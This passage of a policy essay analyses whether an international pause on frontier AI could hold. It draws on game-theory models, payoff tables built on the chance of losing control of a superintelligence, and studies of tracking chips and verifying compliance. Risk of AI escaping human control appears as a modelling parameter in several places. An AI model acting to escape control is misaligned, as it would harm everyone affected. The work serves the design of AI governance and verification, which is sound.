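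Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Equal compute hurts because the follower no longer depends on copying. It would still be six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could reach an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

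A smaller lead has a similar effect. Raschka calculated that China lags by three months, half the lag in the example. If copying supplied the same share of China's progress, China would need roughly six months to catch up, and an agreement on these terms could not start.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and says no evidence guides some of these values. He also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4.

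A more serious problem is that the model counts the follower as the winner once it passes the halted leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day, while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, still loses the race to the top level. The leader restarts on schedule and gets there first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Passing the leader during the pause therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if the follower can use it to disable the leader's data centres.

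Deterrence is also a low standard, because with just enough monitoring to make cheating not worth trying, a cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Few senators would vote for a treaty with that failure rate, but cutting it to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

Leaders who fear AI too much may not carry out a threat to restart. Gan also runs the game with the dangers in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader who discovers cheating would rather wait than join the race, so the threat is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and an agreement becomes possible in month 6.1 but fails again after month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little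 from stopping that they won't pay for monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once. An agreement therefore requires leaders who are frightened enough to stop but not too frightened to restart. Waltz would answer that a cheat cannot be sure the other side will hold back, which is fair, but that uncertainty is an uncomfortable basis for a treaty.

The direction of change in the model holds up despite all these doubts. If chips accumulate during a pause, each side has less and less time to respond to cheating by the other.

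### Would either country want to cheat?

Gan assumes that each government would gain by cheating if it got away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from an assumption made by supporters of an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China has reason to attack the American project before it is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be deadly, and the few people who controlled it in Washington could use it against American democracy. A state that expects all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it thought others were racing.

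They call this a trust dilemma. Each side would rather refrain if it were confident enough that the other would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is best whatever the other side does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. The table is unclear about the payoffs when only one races, but the text implies 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. With those numbers, a state should refrain if its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do so, and even poor inspections would provide enough confidence.

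That low figure depends on racing alone being worth very little. But in another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would not build one. The danger to democracy may also matter little to the people who decide, since a president who expects to control a superintelligence may not object to the power it brings.

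Adding the chance of losing control to the rearmament game helps show how much the result depends on that chance. As before, each side gets 4 if both refrain, and a side that refrains while the other races gets 0. A side that races alone now gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. If both race, each gets 1 if they keep control and 0 if they don't.

With no chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 5 and racing is always best. At a 20 percent chance, racing alone is worth 4 on average, the same as mutual restraint. Above 20 percent, refraining is best if the rival is likely enough to refrain too. At 40 percent, for example, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual racing is worth 0.6. If *p* is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), so refraining is better when *p* is above 37.5 percent.

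| Chance of losing control | Racing alone | Both racing | Refraining is best if the rival is at least this likely to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.9 | never |
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 40% | 3 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 2 | 0.4 | 17% |

In the nuclear game, a satellite photograph that cut each side's confidence in the other to 70 percent could start a race. In the AI game, the same photograph would not change either leader's choice if both put the chance of losing control of the AI at 30 percent or more. The table also scores human extinction no lower than being at a rival's mercy. A leader who scored extinction at −10 instead of 0 would stop preferring to race alone once the chance of losing control reached about 7 percent.

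But the danger does not remove Schelling's problem. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing still pays 0.6 and refraining pays nothing.

The two leaders may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the Chinese put the chance of losing control at 40 percent and the Americans at 10 percent. The Americans will race whatever China does. If the Chinese know this, they will race too, even though they think racing may well kill everyone. The less worried government therefore decides for both. Better inspections would not help, because the Americans don't doubt that China would comply. They would need evidence about the danger itself, such as shared test results and reports of incidents.

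Both sides could also race by mistake. If each put the danger at 40 percent but thought the other put it at 10, both would race even though both would prefer to stop. Saying publicly how worried they are would help, except that a government planning to cheat would say the same. The difference between Xi and Trump over safeguards looks more like a real disagreement than a misunderstanding.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest led both countries to pause. Their model includes a stronger and a weaker country and gives racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest with a fairly predictable result, their formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause can hold once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning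 safely is good. At about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between these thresholds, both would pause if they trusted each other and race if they did not. When the outcome is harder to predict, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

For anyone who thinks extinction is possible, 1.6 is a low threshold. But it rises to as much as 4.2 for a country that is far behind, because that country will probably lose if both pause and may win if it races. In the resulting situation, called Subversion in the paper, the leader pauses and the follower races. This happens because a pause in this model makes the contest safer but does not end it, so the leader still usually wins. A follower would have more reason to accept an agreement that guaranteed it a tie.

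Roussel and colleagues argue that such agreements are becoming more likely because people see AI as increasingly dangerous. They cite open letters, polls, the AI safety institutes and Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. This evidence supports their claim better for the public than for governments. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his science adviser rejects the case for a pause. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work what happens when the two sides disagree about the danger, although governments seem to disagree about it now.

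### Plutonium, chips and files

AI chips take up more room than the plutonium in Schelling's freezing compartment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot sites with 10,000 or more H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, because a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. If a government tries to conceal a site, inspectors cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

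Such sites are large enough to break the 2025 draft's training limit. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would exceed it in little more than a day, and the container would exceed it in about four months. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the limit. But the limit is deliberately low, so it matters more whether a hidden project could overtake everyone else.

Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a similar estimate of a secret project's compute, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s before allowing for detection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a lower figure for a well-run Chinese project, about 0.5 percent of the world's compute.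 Its author, who co-wrote Plan A, still sees about a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the deal or be on course to.

A million chips is about 5 percent of the total, the same share as in Fetter's estimate of unaccounted-for fissile material. But 5 percent of Russia's material would make thousands of bombs, and a few dozen could destroy a country even if that country had far more. A project with 5 percent of the world's chips, by contrast, would have to make faster progress than rivals with far more chips, and its own would be out of date within a few years.

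Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The supply chain is narrow. Only three companies, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but most of the technical tools for checking how the chips are being used need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that checking AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. States might try to hide data centres on the seabed, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that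 nobody yet knows whether underwater sites could be built on the scale needed to train leading models.

Trained models are easier to hide than plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contrasts compute, which is physical and countable, with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. A trained model is a computer file, so it is easy to copy too. If the follower stole the leader's best model, the gap between them would close, and the response window in Gan's model would disappear.

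Better methods are even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret team would need more chips to test them properly. But it could save promising ideas and test them in the first weeks of an open breakout, so the breakout would go faster than its rivals expected.

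If training methods improve enough, hidden chips become more dangerous. Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

Inspectors of AI research would therefore depend heavily on informants. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and puts whistle-blowers first among those for finding secret projects. He suggests extending asylum to informants' families and offering rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and universities but not for a secret government laboratory. The Soviet biological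 weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its size. An AI project would need far fewer people, and if AIs did most of its research, very few people would be in a position to defect.

### How could governments lengthen the response window?

Schelling's warning applies strongly to a pause that leaves large and growing stocks of chips in place. A paused AI power could resume faster than a former nuclear power could rearm, and it could hide models and methods more easily than plutonium. The warning applies less well to what happens after a restart, because the first to restart would still have months of uncertain work ahead and might lose control of the AI it built. Governments can do little about hidden models and methods, but they can decide how many chips each side will have in a crisis.

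Capping those chip stocks would help most. In Gan's argument, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If neither country added computing power, catching up would take as long in the fifth year of a pause as on the first day. A cap would also slow a country that openly quit the pause, and letting stocks decline as chips age would give the other country even more time to respond.

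*Plan A* instead proposes building far more chips. It argues that governments can guard chips more easily than methods, and that plentiful compute lets developers choose safer techniques even when they are less efficient. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts Davidson's warning about the extra chips and estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. At those odds, building up the stock of chips looks unwise. A list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A* concedes that a version relying mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

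Under the proposed safeguard, each side would destroy most of its chips if the deal fails and fall back on a smaller stock, agreed in advance and kept in "cold storage". This resembles Schelling's idea that rivals in a crisis might rearm together, up to a minimum deterrent. It has the same weakness, because both sides must carry out the plan when they trust each other least. If each side held fewer chips from the beginning, it would have fewer to destroy.

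Governments could also make data centres slower to convert to training. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. A state that wanted to break out would first have to rewire its data centres, and inspectors would either see the work or report that the state had expelled them.

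Keeping models and methods secure would slow a follower that relies on copying. In Gan's simulations of a leader that pauses alone, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Plan A would weaken this security by publishing training methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could then use 38 percent of progress, compared with 7 percent under tight security. But publication lets outside scientists judge whether the systems are safe. An agreement that stops progress, as the 2025 draft tries to, would leave less new work to protect, and so less need to choose between security and outside review.

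In Gan's example, a leader that needs two months to restart loses eight months of possible agreement, so each side has reason to keep its teams and data centres ready. Schelling expected former nuclear powers to practise rebuilding for the same reason. But these preparations would also let a side break out quickly, and its rival could not tell whether it planned to do that or only to respond if the other did. The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing before the pause to end it on the same day, with the same new limit for both and the inspectors still in place.
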